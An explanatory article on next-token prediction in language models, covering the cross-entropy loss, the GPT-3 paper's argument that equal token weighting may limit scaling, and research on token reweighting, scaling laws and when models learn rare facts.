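# Limits of next-token prediction: equal token weighting and how far pure prediction can scale

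## What is next-token prediction, and what limits did the GPT-3 authors expect?

Next-token prediction is the training task behind most large language models, including the GPT, Claude and Llama families. A developer takes a large body of text and adjusts the model until, at each point in the text, it gives a high probability to what comes next. The model learns some grammar, arithmetic and geography without anyone programming them in, because they make the next word easier to predict. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with sentences missing their last word. Completing "The square root of 4 is" requires a little mathematics, and naming the author of *A Room of One's Own* requires knowing that Virginia Woolf wrote it.

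Next-token prediction has worked far better than most people expected. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, but also warned that scaling up pure prediction would probably run into limits. One of their reasons was that the training objective gives every token equal weight, whether it is part of a paragraph's key fact or just a comma.

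### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually single tokens, and rare words are split into several.

The model is a function that takes the preceding text, called the context, and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the toy model in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the function again.

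Training compares the probabilities with the token that really came next. The per-token loss, also called the cross-entropy loss, is

loss = −ln p(actual next token | preceding tokens)

The loss is measured in nats when it uses the natural logarithm. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 on that token. The loss is 0.69 nats at a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 nats at 0.01, so it is high when the model is confident in a wrong token.

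The calculation below uses the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw." Each word is one token, and so is the full stop. The starting context is "Marie", and the probabilities are made up.

| Preceding text | Actual next token | Probability | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie | Curie | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Marie Curie | was | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Marie Curie was | born | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Marie Curie was born | in | 0.80 | 0.22 |
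| Marie Curie was born in | Warsaw | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | . | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The losses add up to 7.13, and dividing by six gives an average of 1.19 nats per token. For a text with T predictions the general formula is

L = (1/T) × Σ −ln p(token t | all tokens before t)

and training consists of changing the model's parameters, the numbers inside the function, in small steps that lower L. Researchers often report the exponential of the average loss, the perplexity, which here is about 3.3. Roughly speaking, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing each time among three or so equally likely tokens.

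Equal weighting means that every token's loss counts the same in the training loss. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) multiplies each token's loss by a weight, and ordinary training is the special case in which every weight is 1. Reweighting uses other values, and a weight of 0 removes a token's loss from the total.

The Curie sentence shows why someone might want to weight some tokens more than others. Suppose training raises the probability of "Warsaw" from 0.25 to 0.50. The average loss falls from 1.19 to 1.07. Raising the probability of "was" from 0.20 to 0.40 lowers the average by the same amount, because doubling any token's probability reduces that token's loss by 0.69 nats. Anyone who wants to know where Curie was born benefits a good deal from the first improvement and hardly at all from the second.

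Equally weighted tokens contribute unequally to the loss, because the loss on a token is larger the worse the model predicted it. In the example, "born" accounts for about a third of the total loss and "in" for 3%, though being hard to predict is different from being important. The choice of training text also gives some tokens more influence. Brown and colleagues drew 60% of GPT-3's training text from a filtered scrape of the web and only 3% from Wikipedia, but the scrape was so large that training covered less than half of it, while it went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. A token on Wikipedia therefore entered the loss nearly eight times as often as a token in the scrape. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* interprets token weights as a form of data curation. Data curation can likewise be seen as a form of weighting, since GPT-3's developers ranked whole datasets by importance.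 Within a document, every token that came up in training still had the same weight.

### Stages of training

The correct answer at each position is the next token of the text, so nobody has to label the data. This is called self-supervision, and it lets developers train on hundreds of billions of tokens. The long first stage of training that uses it is called pre-training, and a model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 as a base model. They trained it on 300 billion tokens, then gave it tasks purely as text, without changing its parameters further.

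Everything after that is post-training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into two parts. Instruction tuning continues next-token prediction with the same cross-entropy loss, now on examples of requests with good responses. Preference alignment then uses people's judgements about which of two responses is better, often through reinforcement learning, which trains the model using rewards given to its own outputs. A finished chatbot is therefore usually trained on both prediction and preference objectives.

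During pre-training, the model predicts each token from the true preceding text, even when its earlier predictions were wrong. If the text reads "Marie Curie" and the model's best guess after "Marie" was "Antoinette", it still predicts the next word from "Marie Curie". Practitioners call this teacher forcing. When the model generates text in use, it must continue from its own output, including any mistakes.

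GPT-3 and its successors predict from left to right. The main alternative is masked prediction, in which the developer hides tokens within a passage and trains the model to fill them in from the text on both sides, so these models are also called bidirectional. BERT is the best-known family. They are useful for sorting and labelling text, but developers do not normally use them to write it.

### The passage in the GPT-3 paper

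GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier non-sparse language model. Most of the May 2020 paper reports how much this size improved performance. The warning about the limits of next-token prediction takes up about one paragraph of the fifth section, on limitations. It can be set out as an argument with three premises.

1. The training objective gives all tokens the same weight and has no means of telling important predictions from unimportant ones.
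2. With such an objective a user has to force each task into the form of a prediction, whereas useful systems, for example virtual assistants, might be better thought of as taking actions towards goals.
3. Models trained on text lack other experience of the world, such as video or physical interaction, and so miss much of its context.

Brown and colleagues concluded that scaling pure self-supervised prediction "is likely to hit limits" and that a different approach will probably have to supplement it. They suggested three possible additions: learning the objective from people, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and adding modalities such as images.

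For the premise about tokens, Brown and colleagues cited earlier work that had improved question answering with salient span masking, which hides names and dates in particular. They cited no such work for the premise about tasks, but their own results illustrate it. The LAMBADA test asks for the last word of a passage. A left-to-right model cannot tell that exactly one word should follow, so it spreads its probability over longer continuations that are also good English. GPT-3 scored 76.2% without examples and 86.4% when it was first shown several solved fill-in-the-blank examples, so ten points depended on how the task was presented as text. The same examples lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20%, so the improvement also depended on scale. As for experience of the world, they had noticed informally that GPT-3 struggled with everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in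 the fridge, although it did well on one dataset meant to test that subject.

Brown and colleagues applied the claim to scaling up any model of this general type, "whether autoregressive or bidirectional", where "autoregressive" means generating text from left to right. Just before, they had raised a narrower worry, that GPT-3 might do badly at comparing two sentences because it could not look in both directions. A masked model would help with that but not with the broader problem, since it too normally gives equal weight to all the tokens it has to fill in.

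Brown and colleagues ran no experiments to test these limits. They trained GPT-3 and seven smaller models with the same objective, and did not compare them with any model of similar size trained on reweighted tokens, on masked text or towards a goal. Their scaling results mostly point against such limits, since the loss kept falling with computation along the expected curve, with at most a slight bend. When discussing LAMBADA, they quoted other researchers' view that enlarging hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward", and replied that the path still looked promising. They cited the same work for the premise about experience of the world. The warning is therefore best read as the considered opinion of people who had just seen scaling succeed, which carries some weight, though much less than a measurement would.

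The argument also has a gap, because some tokens mattering more than others does not by itself imply a limit. The important tokens are still in the loss, and a better model will still predict them better. Dario Amodei, who led the GPT-3 research and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, suggested a testable mechanism to fill this gap in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. He said that if scaling did reach a limit, and the architecture was not the cause, he would suspect the next-word loss. Programming at a very high level depends on a few rare tokens, while most of the loss comes from surface features of the text, so the signal from the rare tokens could be lost in the noise. He added that he did not expect this to happen.

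In the same interview, Amodei recalled that in 2020 he believed further scaling would work but wondered whether adding reinforcement learning would be more efficient. This is a recollection from three years later, but it suggests that at least one GPT-3 author was as concerned about efficiency as about a hard limit. In early 2026, in a second conversation with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he listed both the pre-training objective and reinforcement learning towards a goal among the objectives that "can scale to the moon", and said that current practice uses the first and then the second. Amodei runs a company that sells the resulting models, so he is not a neutral judge of their prospects. Still, his position is compatible with the 2020 passage, which proposed supplementing pure prediction.

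### Four questions in one

The word "limits" is ambiguous. The passage mixes at least four questions, and answering one does little to answer the others.

One question is whether equal weighting is wasteful. A model has a finite number of parameters and a finite amount of training, and some of both goes into choices between "was" and "is". If other weights would produce the same abilities with less computation, then equal weighting is inefficient, but it would not follow that any ability is out of reach. The direct test is to train two models that differ only in how they weight tokens.

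A separate question is whether predicting one token at a time misses something, however the tokens are weighted. Teacher forcing gives the model the correct text up to the current token, so during training it never has to recover from its own errors or steer a long passage towards a chosen end. Someone could consider this a serious defect without caring whether names and commas are weighted equally.

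The loss may also have a minimum above zero. After "Marie Curie was", a writer might continue with "born", "a", "the" or "awarded", and no model can give all of them a probability near 1, so some loss remains at any scale. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for the loss as a function of model size, data and computation, often include a term for this irreducible part. It is far from obvious whether it limits what a model can learn to do. Brown and colleagues considered a related worry, that a falling loss might reflect only spurious details of the training text, and answered that performance had improved across a broad range of tasks as the loss fell.

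Finally, a model with a low loss may not produce what users want. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) appeared four months after the GPT-3 paper and shared four of its authors, including Amodei. It restated the complaint about weighting in terms of errors. The usual objective does not distinguish between making up a fact and picking the wrong synonym, and it rewards a model for imitating any bad writing in the training examples. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human judgements to the human-written originals 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to predict human-written summaries. Part of the advantage came from length, since the models trained on human judgements wrote longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length differences explained about a third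 of the gap between the two kinds of training.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found more direct evidence that a model can become more useful while its loss gets worse. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations by hired labelers, going through the data 16 times. The loss on held-out demonstrations began to get worse after the first pass, but people's ratings of the outputs kept improving with further passes. This loss came from fine-tuning on a small dataset, so the result is only weak evidence about pre-training on web text, where a lower loss has generally gone with better performance.

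Ouyang and colleagues also found that people preferred the outputs of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further with human feedback, even when it had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. They called the next-token objective "misaligned" with the aim of following a user's instructions. At equal size, people chose InstructGPT over GPT-3 85% of the time, but this fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. Part of the objective's apparent failure therefore came from prompting, because GPT-3 already had some abilities that a bare instruction did not bring out.

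## Does equal weighting change what a perfect model would learn?

Equal weighting does not harm a perfect model, meaning one that can assign any probabilities to the next token after any context and that trains on unlimited text for as long as necessary. Such a model learns exactly how often each token follows each context, whether the token is a comma or part of a key fact. Some alternatives to equal weighting would make it learn the wrong probabilities.

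### Why equal weights are the default

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the per-token losses add up to the negative logarithm of the text's probability. In the Marie Curie example, 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.0008, and −ln 0.0008 is 7.13, the total loss for the sentence. Minimizing the equally weighted total therefore means finding the model that makes the training text most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood, their standard way of fitting a model.

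With equal weights, splitting a word into more tokens also doesn't change its total loss, as long as the model gives the whole word the same probability. If "Warsaw" were two tokens, "War" and "saw", each with a probability of 0.5, their losses would add up to 1.39, the same as the loss on a single "Warsaw" token with a probability of 0.25.

The total loss on a text, measured in bits, is also about the size of the file the text could be compressed to. Arithmetic coding compresses text by using a model's probabilities to give likely texts short codes. According to *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), the best possible code for a text has a length of minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, and arithmetic coding comes within about two bits of that. The Curie sentence would take 11 bits after its first word, whereas identifying each token by its number in a 50,000-token vocabulary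 would take 16 bits per token, or 96 in all. Training a language model with equal weights therefore trains it to compress text, and a bit used to encode a comma takes up as much of the compressed file as a bit used to encode a city's name. The GPT-3 paper's criticism of equal weighting is that some of those bits matter more to readers than others.

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are correct. Suppose that after some context the next token is v with true probability p(v), and the model gives it q(v). The average loss there is

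−Σ p(v) ln q(v)

and it is smallest when q equals p. If two tokens have true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a model that gives exactly those has an average loss of 0.67 nats. A model that gives 0.82 and 0.18 has an average loss of 0.80. In the theory of forecasting, a score with this property is called strictly proper, and Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, explain that such scores encourage honest forecasts. Even *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, which argues for unequal weights in practice, accepts that equal weights are preferable with infinite data, for this reason.

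"Correct" here means matching the text, even where the text is wrong about the world. If 2% of leaflets misprint a dose, a perfect model gives the misprint a probability of 2%.

### What other weights would do

The effect of reweighting depends on whether the weight is set before the next token is known. If the weight depends only on the preceding text and is above zero, a perfect model would learn the same probabilities. For example, suppose a developer triples the loss on every prediction that comes after "was born in". This triples the average loss for that context, but the same probabilities still minimize it. The model's predictions in other contexts don't change either, because a perfect model can set its probabilities in each context separately. If the weight is zero, the model can predict anything in that context.

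Weights that depend on the token to be predicted do move the target. The average loss becomes −Σ w(v) p(v) ln q(v). Dividing it by the sum of all the products w(v)p(v) does not move its minimum, and the divided products add up to 1, so they behave like probabilities. The expression is then an ordinary average loss with those probabilities in place of the true ones, and the best prediction is

q(v) = w(v) p(v) / Σ w(u) p(u)

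where the sum runs over all tokens u. Say the next token is a name with probability 0.6 and an ordinary word with probability 0.4, and the developer gives names a weight of 3 and other words a weight of 1. The products are 1.8 and 0.4, so the model learns 0.82 and 0.18. It is no longer calibrated, which means that its probabilities no longer match how often things happen, and it will write too many names. Anyone who knows the weights can divide them out and recover 0.6 and 0.4, provided that none of them is zero.

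Lerch and colleagues show how badly it can mislead to judge forecasts only on selected outcomes. In a simulation, they compared a perfect forecast with an "extremist" one that they had shifted upwards. The perfect forecast had a much better average log score over all outcomes, 1.22 against 5.90, where lower is better. On only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist forecast scored better, 1.88 against 2.30. Judging a language model only on the places where a name did occur would similarly favour a model that predicts names everywhere.

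Some scoring rules emphasize certain outcomes without this distortion. One that Lerch and colleagues discuss would apply the full loss when a name occurs. When another word occurs, the loss would depend only on the total probability the model had put on names, so the true probabilities would still score best. But in several of their simulations, the ordinary log score was better than such weighted scores at telling a correct forecast from an incorrect one, even when the emphasis was on rare outcomes. They explain this with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which applies when one of the two forecasts is exactly right. Caring most about rare outcomes is therefore not enough reason to abandon equal weights.

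A developer can also shift the target by accident. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how much longer a text would run, and warned against averaging the loss within each text before averaging across texts. This weights each token by one divided by the text's length, which is unknown until the text ends. Their proof is for squared error, but the formula above gives the same result for next-token prediction. Suppose that after the same 100 tokens, half the texts stop and the other half continue to 300. Tokens in the short texts get three times the weight, so the model learns a 0.75 chance of stopping at that point instead of 0.5.

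### Equal weight is not equal influence

A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary and then converts the logits into probabilities. Training changes the model according to the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to small changes. Li, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that the gradient on the correct token's logit is the token's probability minus 1. Its size is 0.01 for a comma predicted at 0.99 and 0.8 for a token predicted at 0.2, so training pushes the less expected token's logit up eighty times as hard. Giving the comma ten times the weight would raise the size of its gradient only to 0.1. A predictable comma therefore hardly changes the model, although it takes as much computation as any other token.

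A large gradient does not always mean that there is something to learn. Li and colleagues point out that a low-probability token may carry new information, or may just be a mistake or one of several acceptable wordings. Consider a text that records the tosses of a fair coin. The best a model can do is give "heads" and "tails" a probability of 0.5 each. Every "heads" then pushes the logit for "heads" up by 0.5, and every "tails" pushes it down by 0.5. In general, the average gradient on a token's logit is q(v) − p(v), which is zero once the model is right. In a finite batch the pushes rarely cancel exactly, and over 100 tosses noise typically leaves an average push of about 0.05 up or down.

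Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VCORE*, conclude that trivially easy and hopelessly ambiguous predictions both have little learning value. The easy ones barely change the model, while the ambiguous ones keep changing it at random. In favor of equal weights, they point out that the gradient from each batch is then an unbiased estimate of the gradient over all the text the developer wants to model. The random changes average out over enough batches, but a bias would remain.

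### Two meanings of "important"

A token can be important because learning to predict it improves the model's other predictions, or because getting it wrong does damage. Gong and colleagues measure usefulness for learning by how closely a token's gradient aligns with the gradient of the overall loss. How much damage an error does depends on how people use the output.

In the instruction "Take 5 mg once daily", changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" makes it a tenfold overdose, while changing "once daily" to "once a day" makes no difference to the patient. If the model gives the original wording a probability of 0.97 in both places, the loss is 0.03 nats in each. The dose may also teach the model very little, because the right number for one drug is almost no help in predicting other texts, whereas phrases like "once daily" recur often. A method that prioritizes tokens by how much they teach the model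 could therefore skip the dose, and one that prioritizes them by how dangerous an error would be could devote a lot of training to facts that help with nothing else. The passage in the GPT-3 paper did not separate these two aims.

Defenders of equal weights have a good reply about damage, which is that it can be taken into account when someone uses the model. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) note in *Omnipredictors* that with the true probabilities one can work out the best action for any set of losses, without retraining. Suppose a wrong dose counts as a loss of 100 and asking a pharmacist as a loss of 1. If the dose has a 0.97 probability of being right, writing it has an expected loss of 0.03 × 100 = 3, so the program should ask. A wrong choice between "once daily" and "once a day" might be a loss of only 0.1, so at the same probability the program should just write. The reply assumes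 that somebody does this calculation. A chatbot that simply draws tokens according to their probabilities would get the dose wrong three times in a hundred.

The reply is much weaker when the probabilities are only approximate. Suppose the true probability is 0.97 but the model gives 0.995. The program then calculates the expected harm of writing the dose as 0.5 and writes it, although the real expected harm is 3. Correcting the error would lower the average loss at that position by only 0.03 nats, and equal weighting treats that reduction the same as an equally small one on a harmless word.

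Gopalan and colleagues add that learning the true probabilities from examples is impossible in general, and that the best fit for a limited model can depend on the loss function. In one example, a model must separate positive from negative cases with a straight line, and the best direction for the line depends on how heavily false alarms are weighted relative to misses. Recalibrating the output afterwards does not help, because it does not change the line's direction. They also show that a predictor calibrated within many different subgroups can do almost as well as the best model from a given class, for a broad family of loss functions. Fitting a limited model by log loss does not guarantee this, so it is an open question how far the reply holds for language models.

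### Limited data, capacity and training time

The objection to equal weights is therefore about limits on data, model capacity and training time. A drug's dose may appear only a few times in the training text, the model may lack the parameters to store it, or training may stop before the model has learned it. In each case the model has to make some errors, and the weights can influence which tokens it gets wrong.

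Statistical theory supports this, at least for simpler models. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) studied models that will face a different mix of inputs from the one they trained on. They proved that if some setting of the model's parameters gives the true probabilities, no method beats ordinary unweighted fitting by more than a constant factor. Giving more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs needs more data in that case, but it can be the better choice when no setting gives the true probabilities. They suggest that large modern models come close to having such a setting, but their worked examples are much simpler, such as linear and logistic regression, and the suggestion remains untested for language models.

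Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained large neural networks to tell photographs of cats and dogs apart, weighting one class up to 256 times as much as the other. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after enough passes through the data they surprisingly no longer clearly affected how many test images the networks called dogs. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting points (78%), although the 82% figure compared majority votes over nine runs.

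This fits the formula for outcome-dependent weights. If a picture certainly shows a cat, the true probability is 1, and multiplying it by any weight and rescaling gives 1 again. But the effect of weighting also faded when Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the training images the wrong label, because the network could memorize the wrong labels. Once a network fits every example, it has no errors left to trade off against each other. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored some of the effect. Removing some of the cats from the training set did change the predictions, and reweighting the remaining ones did not undo the change, so in these experiments weighting was not equivalent to choosing the data.

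Later work mostly agrees. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a theoretical account of the fading, and a small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reproduced the fading on the same photographs. To study what happens before the effect fades, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four classes of images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Two classes had 100 examples each and the other two had ten each. With equal weights, the network could tell the common classes apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With more weight on the rare classes, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both kinds of training end at the same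 solution, and the weights only change how fast the network learns each distinction.

Despite these results, weights probably still matter for large language models. Their effect fades only if a network keeps going through its data until it fits every example, and pre-training usually stops long before that, as it did on GPT-3's web scrape. Fine-tuning involves more repetition, usually three or four passes, but when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases, the effect of the most extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle. Language models therefore probably finish training before the effect of weights fades, and what they have learned by the end depends partly on what they learn first.

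## What does a limited model learn first when every token counts the same?

A model with limited capacity lowers its average loss most by learning patterns that come up often and improve its predictions a lot each time. Suppose a rule of English grammar helps with one token in a thousand and saves 0.5 nats each time. Learning it lowers the average loss by 0.0005 nats per token. A drug's dose might come up once in a hundred million tokens and save 5 nats, which lowers the average loss by 0.00000005 nats per token. Learning the grammar rule therefore lowers the loss ten thousand times as much, and the training objective does not account for the harm a wrong dose could cause. If the two take up different amounts of capacity, they should be compared by how much each lowers the loss per unit of capacity.

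### Skills ranked by frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a formula. They assumed that a model's knowledge comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a single fact or a skill such as continuing a numbered list, and at any time the model either has it or lacks it. They ranked these skills from the most to the least frequently useful, and assumed that the share of tokens relying on skill number k is

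p(k) = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive number and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, which makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that each token relies on one skill, and that its loss is B before the model learns the skill and A afterwards. A model that has learned the first n skills then has an average loss of

L(n) = A + (B − A) × Σ p(k), summed over all k greater than n

The sum of k^−(α+1) beyond n is close to n^−α / α, so

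L(n) ≈ A + (B − A) × n^−α / (α ζ(α+1))

The part of the loss that learning can remove therefore falls as n^−α. The model learns each skill all at once, but there are so many skills, with such different frequencies, that the average loss falls smoothly, as it does in real language models.

With α = 0.1, the frequency of the kth most common skill is proportional to k^−1.1. A skill ten times rarer than another is therefore about eight times (10^(1/1.1)) as far down the list, regardless of its importance. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, a model needs about eight times as many parameters to reach the rarer skill. If the amount of text is the bottleneck and every skill takes the same number of examples, the model needs ten times as much text.

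Each rare skill accounts for very little of the loss, but together they still account for much of it, so a model can always gain by learning more of them. With the same α, a model that has learned the thousand most common skills has about 47% of the removable loss left, and one that has learned the million most common still has 24%.

Michaud and colleagues first tested their model on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small network received a string of 100 bits and had to work out whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. Some subtasks came up much more often than others. The networks learned individual subtasks suddenly, roughly from the most to the least frequent, while the average loss fell smoothly along the predicted curve.

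Their evidence from language models is much weaker. They measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for open models from the Pythia family, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The average loss fell as a power of model size, with α = 0.083, once they left out the largest model, which did not fit the curve. They then took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those with similar gradients, assuming that the model uses the same skill to predict them. Group size fell as a power of rank, with an exponent of about 1.24. The formula predicts 1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the match is only rough.

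The loss on most tokens also dropped at several model sizes instead of only one. If the theory is right, this means most tokens rely on several skills. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

### A threshold for rare facts

This theory leaves open whether a language model would fail to learn facts it has room for. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* by training models on ordinary web text mixed with biographies of invented people. Each biography contained five facts (birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer), and the researchers varied the biographies' share of the training tokens. To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it continued with exactly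 the right answer.

Gu and colleagues trained models with 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens, including 320,000 biographies. Accuracy stayed near zero when biographies made up 25% of the tokens or less, and began to rise steadily only above 30%. With 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies, accuracy rose from near zero at a 30% share to 80% at a 40% share. They found the same pattern when they kept the share fixed and increased the model's size. Accuracy was near zero up to some size and then quickly rose above 60%.

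Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens, with biographies making up 20% of the text. Each biography appeared around 3,000 times, but accuracy was still near zero. Lack of capacity does not explain this, because models of the same size learned most of the biographies when these made up a larger share of the text. Gu and colleagues also cite an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li that models can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, this model could store 140 million bits, or about 440 per biography, while a birth date within a given century takes only about 15.

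Gu and colleagues explain the threshold with an idealized learner that uses a fixed number of bits of capacity to get the lowest possible average loss. Storing a fact takes as many bits as the fact contains and lowers the loss by that many bits each time the fact comes up, so each bit of capacity used on a fact lowers the average loss by the fact's frequency. Capacity used on web text has diminishing returns, because the learner stores the most useful patterns first. It therefore stores a fact only once another bit used on web text would lower the average loss by less than the fact's frequency. The biographies were all equally frequent, so they all became worth storing at about the same point, which is why accuracy rose so suddenly.

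If the loss on web text falls towards a floor as c × M^−α, where M is the model's capacity, the next bit of capacity lowers it by αc × M^−(α+1). Setting this equal to the fact's frequency gives

threshold frequency ∝ M^−(α+1)

The quantization model leads to the same formula. In that model, the number of skills n grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and the last skill learned has a frequency proportional to n^−(α+1).

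To measure the exponent, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups with very unequal frequencies. Going from common to rare, they took the frequency of the first group on which accuracy fell below 80% as the threshold. This threshold fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 1.152, fairly close to the 1.283 they predicted from the loss on web text. At the measured exponent, a model ten times larger learns facts about 14 times rarer.

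They also tested three families of open models, Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, on real facts. It is hard to count how often a fact appears in those models' training text, so they used visits to the relevant Wikipedia page as a stand-in. The popularity at which accuracy reached 60% again fell roughly as a power of model size, though at a different rate in each family. A similar threshold appeared when they trained models to calculate the slope of a line through two points, so the thresholds are not limited to facts about people.

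Gu and colleagues improved the 410-million-parameter model's recall by discarding some of the biographies. When they kept only half, the remaining ones came up more often, and accuracy rose from near zero to 37%. Keeping 56% gave 40%, but keeping 62.5% put every biography below the threshold again, and accuracy fell back to near zero. Discarding a biography gives it a weight of zero, so here the model learned much more from a very unequal weighting than from an equal one.

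### When a model learns each token

The biographies all had the same form, while real text mixes everything from commas to computer code. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed the loss on individual tokens of real text. On a typical token, the loss stays high for a while, drops within a fairly short period and then stays low. They fitted the loss at training step t with an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid:

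loss(t) ≈ low + drop × (1 − σ(s × (t − τ)))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), s is the steepness of the drop, and τ is its midpoint, which they call the token's learning time. If a token's loss goes from 4 nats to 0.5, the drop is 3.5 and the loss at time τ is 2.25.

Wang and colleagues made more than 110 training runs. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens to study the course of training, and a 290-million-parameter model 50 times, on 1 to 35 billion tokens, to study the effect of more data. To study model size, they trained 60 models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each, so the largest models saw a thirtieth as much text as the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

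Tokens differed mainly in when their loss dropped, and much less in the shape of the drop. Many were learned early, and the number learned later fell off roughly as a power law, leaving a long tail. Wang and colleagues then replaced every token's drop with the same average shape, centred on that token's learning time. The resulting curves closely matched how fast the overall loss fell, whether they varied training time, data or model size. The smooth fall in average loss therefore mostly reflects how many tokens the model is learning at each point.

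On average, models learned rarer tokens later. They learned tokens from books, scientific papers and general web text before those from mathematics, and tokens from reasoning and code last. They also learned tokens that could be predicted from a few preceding words before tokens that needed hundreds.

These results are good evidence for a long tail of learning times, but weaker evidence that learning happens in sudden steps. The fitted sigmoid can be steep or shallow, so it may blur several small drops into one. Michaud and colleagues found that most tokens improve at several model sizes, which suggests that such blurring does happen. Wang and colleagues describe the sigmoid as a simple way to find the main drop in noisy data, and do not claim that losses follow it exactly.

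They also used the learning times to speed up training. They estimated learning times for a billion tokens with a 290-million-parameter reference model, and ranked texts by the share of their tokens that the model learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then resumed training from step 2,000 with more of the highest-ranked texts and fewer of the lowest-ranked. The loss on text held back from training fell 11% faster than with the original mixture. In a second experiment, they kept adjusting the mixture towards the texts on which they expected the most progress, and training was about 12% faster.

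Both experiments reweighted whole texts, because a model has to process all the preceding tokens anyway to predict a later one. They show that weighting tokens equally in training is somewhat wasteful, even when the goal is to lower a validation loss that counts every token the same. But the method favours whatever the model is about to learn, which may have little to do with what matters to users. Both experiments also used only a 290-million-parameter model, so the gain at larger sizes is unknown.

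Further experiments with artificial arithmetic problems suggest that when a model gets extra training on a problem matters a lot. Extra training on problems near the model's current level made it reach a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times sooner, while extra training on much harder problems hardly helped. Wang and colleagues also took problems that the reference model had never learned and replaced their answers with random wrong ones. This barely changed the validation loss, so at that stage the model had learned about as much from the correct answers as it would have from noise. Giving difficult tokens more weight from the start of training may therefore achieve very little.

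### Exceptions to the frequency order

How often a fact appears in the training data predicts fairly well whether a model will learn it, but there are many exceptions. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the people, places and other entities in every Wikipedia article, then trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia alone. The labels let them count how many passages mentioned both the subject and the answer of a question, even where the text used a nickname or a pronoun. Overall, the models recalled frequent facts better, and this count predicted accuracy better than the popularity of the Wikipedia page did.

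Gottesman and colleagues then compared versions of the largest model saved 20,000 training steps apart. Between one version and the next, the model learned 8% of the rarest facts, which appeared in at most ten passages, and forgot 5.2% of the facts that appeared in more than a thousand. The wording of the passages may explain part of this, because among frequent facts the model did slightly better on those whose passages named both entities explicitly. The model may also have guessed some of the rare facts, since one correct answer was enough for a fact to count as learned, and a model can sometimes guess a person's country or religion from their name.

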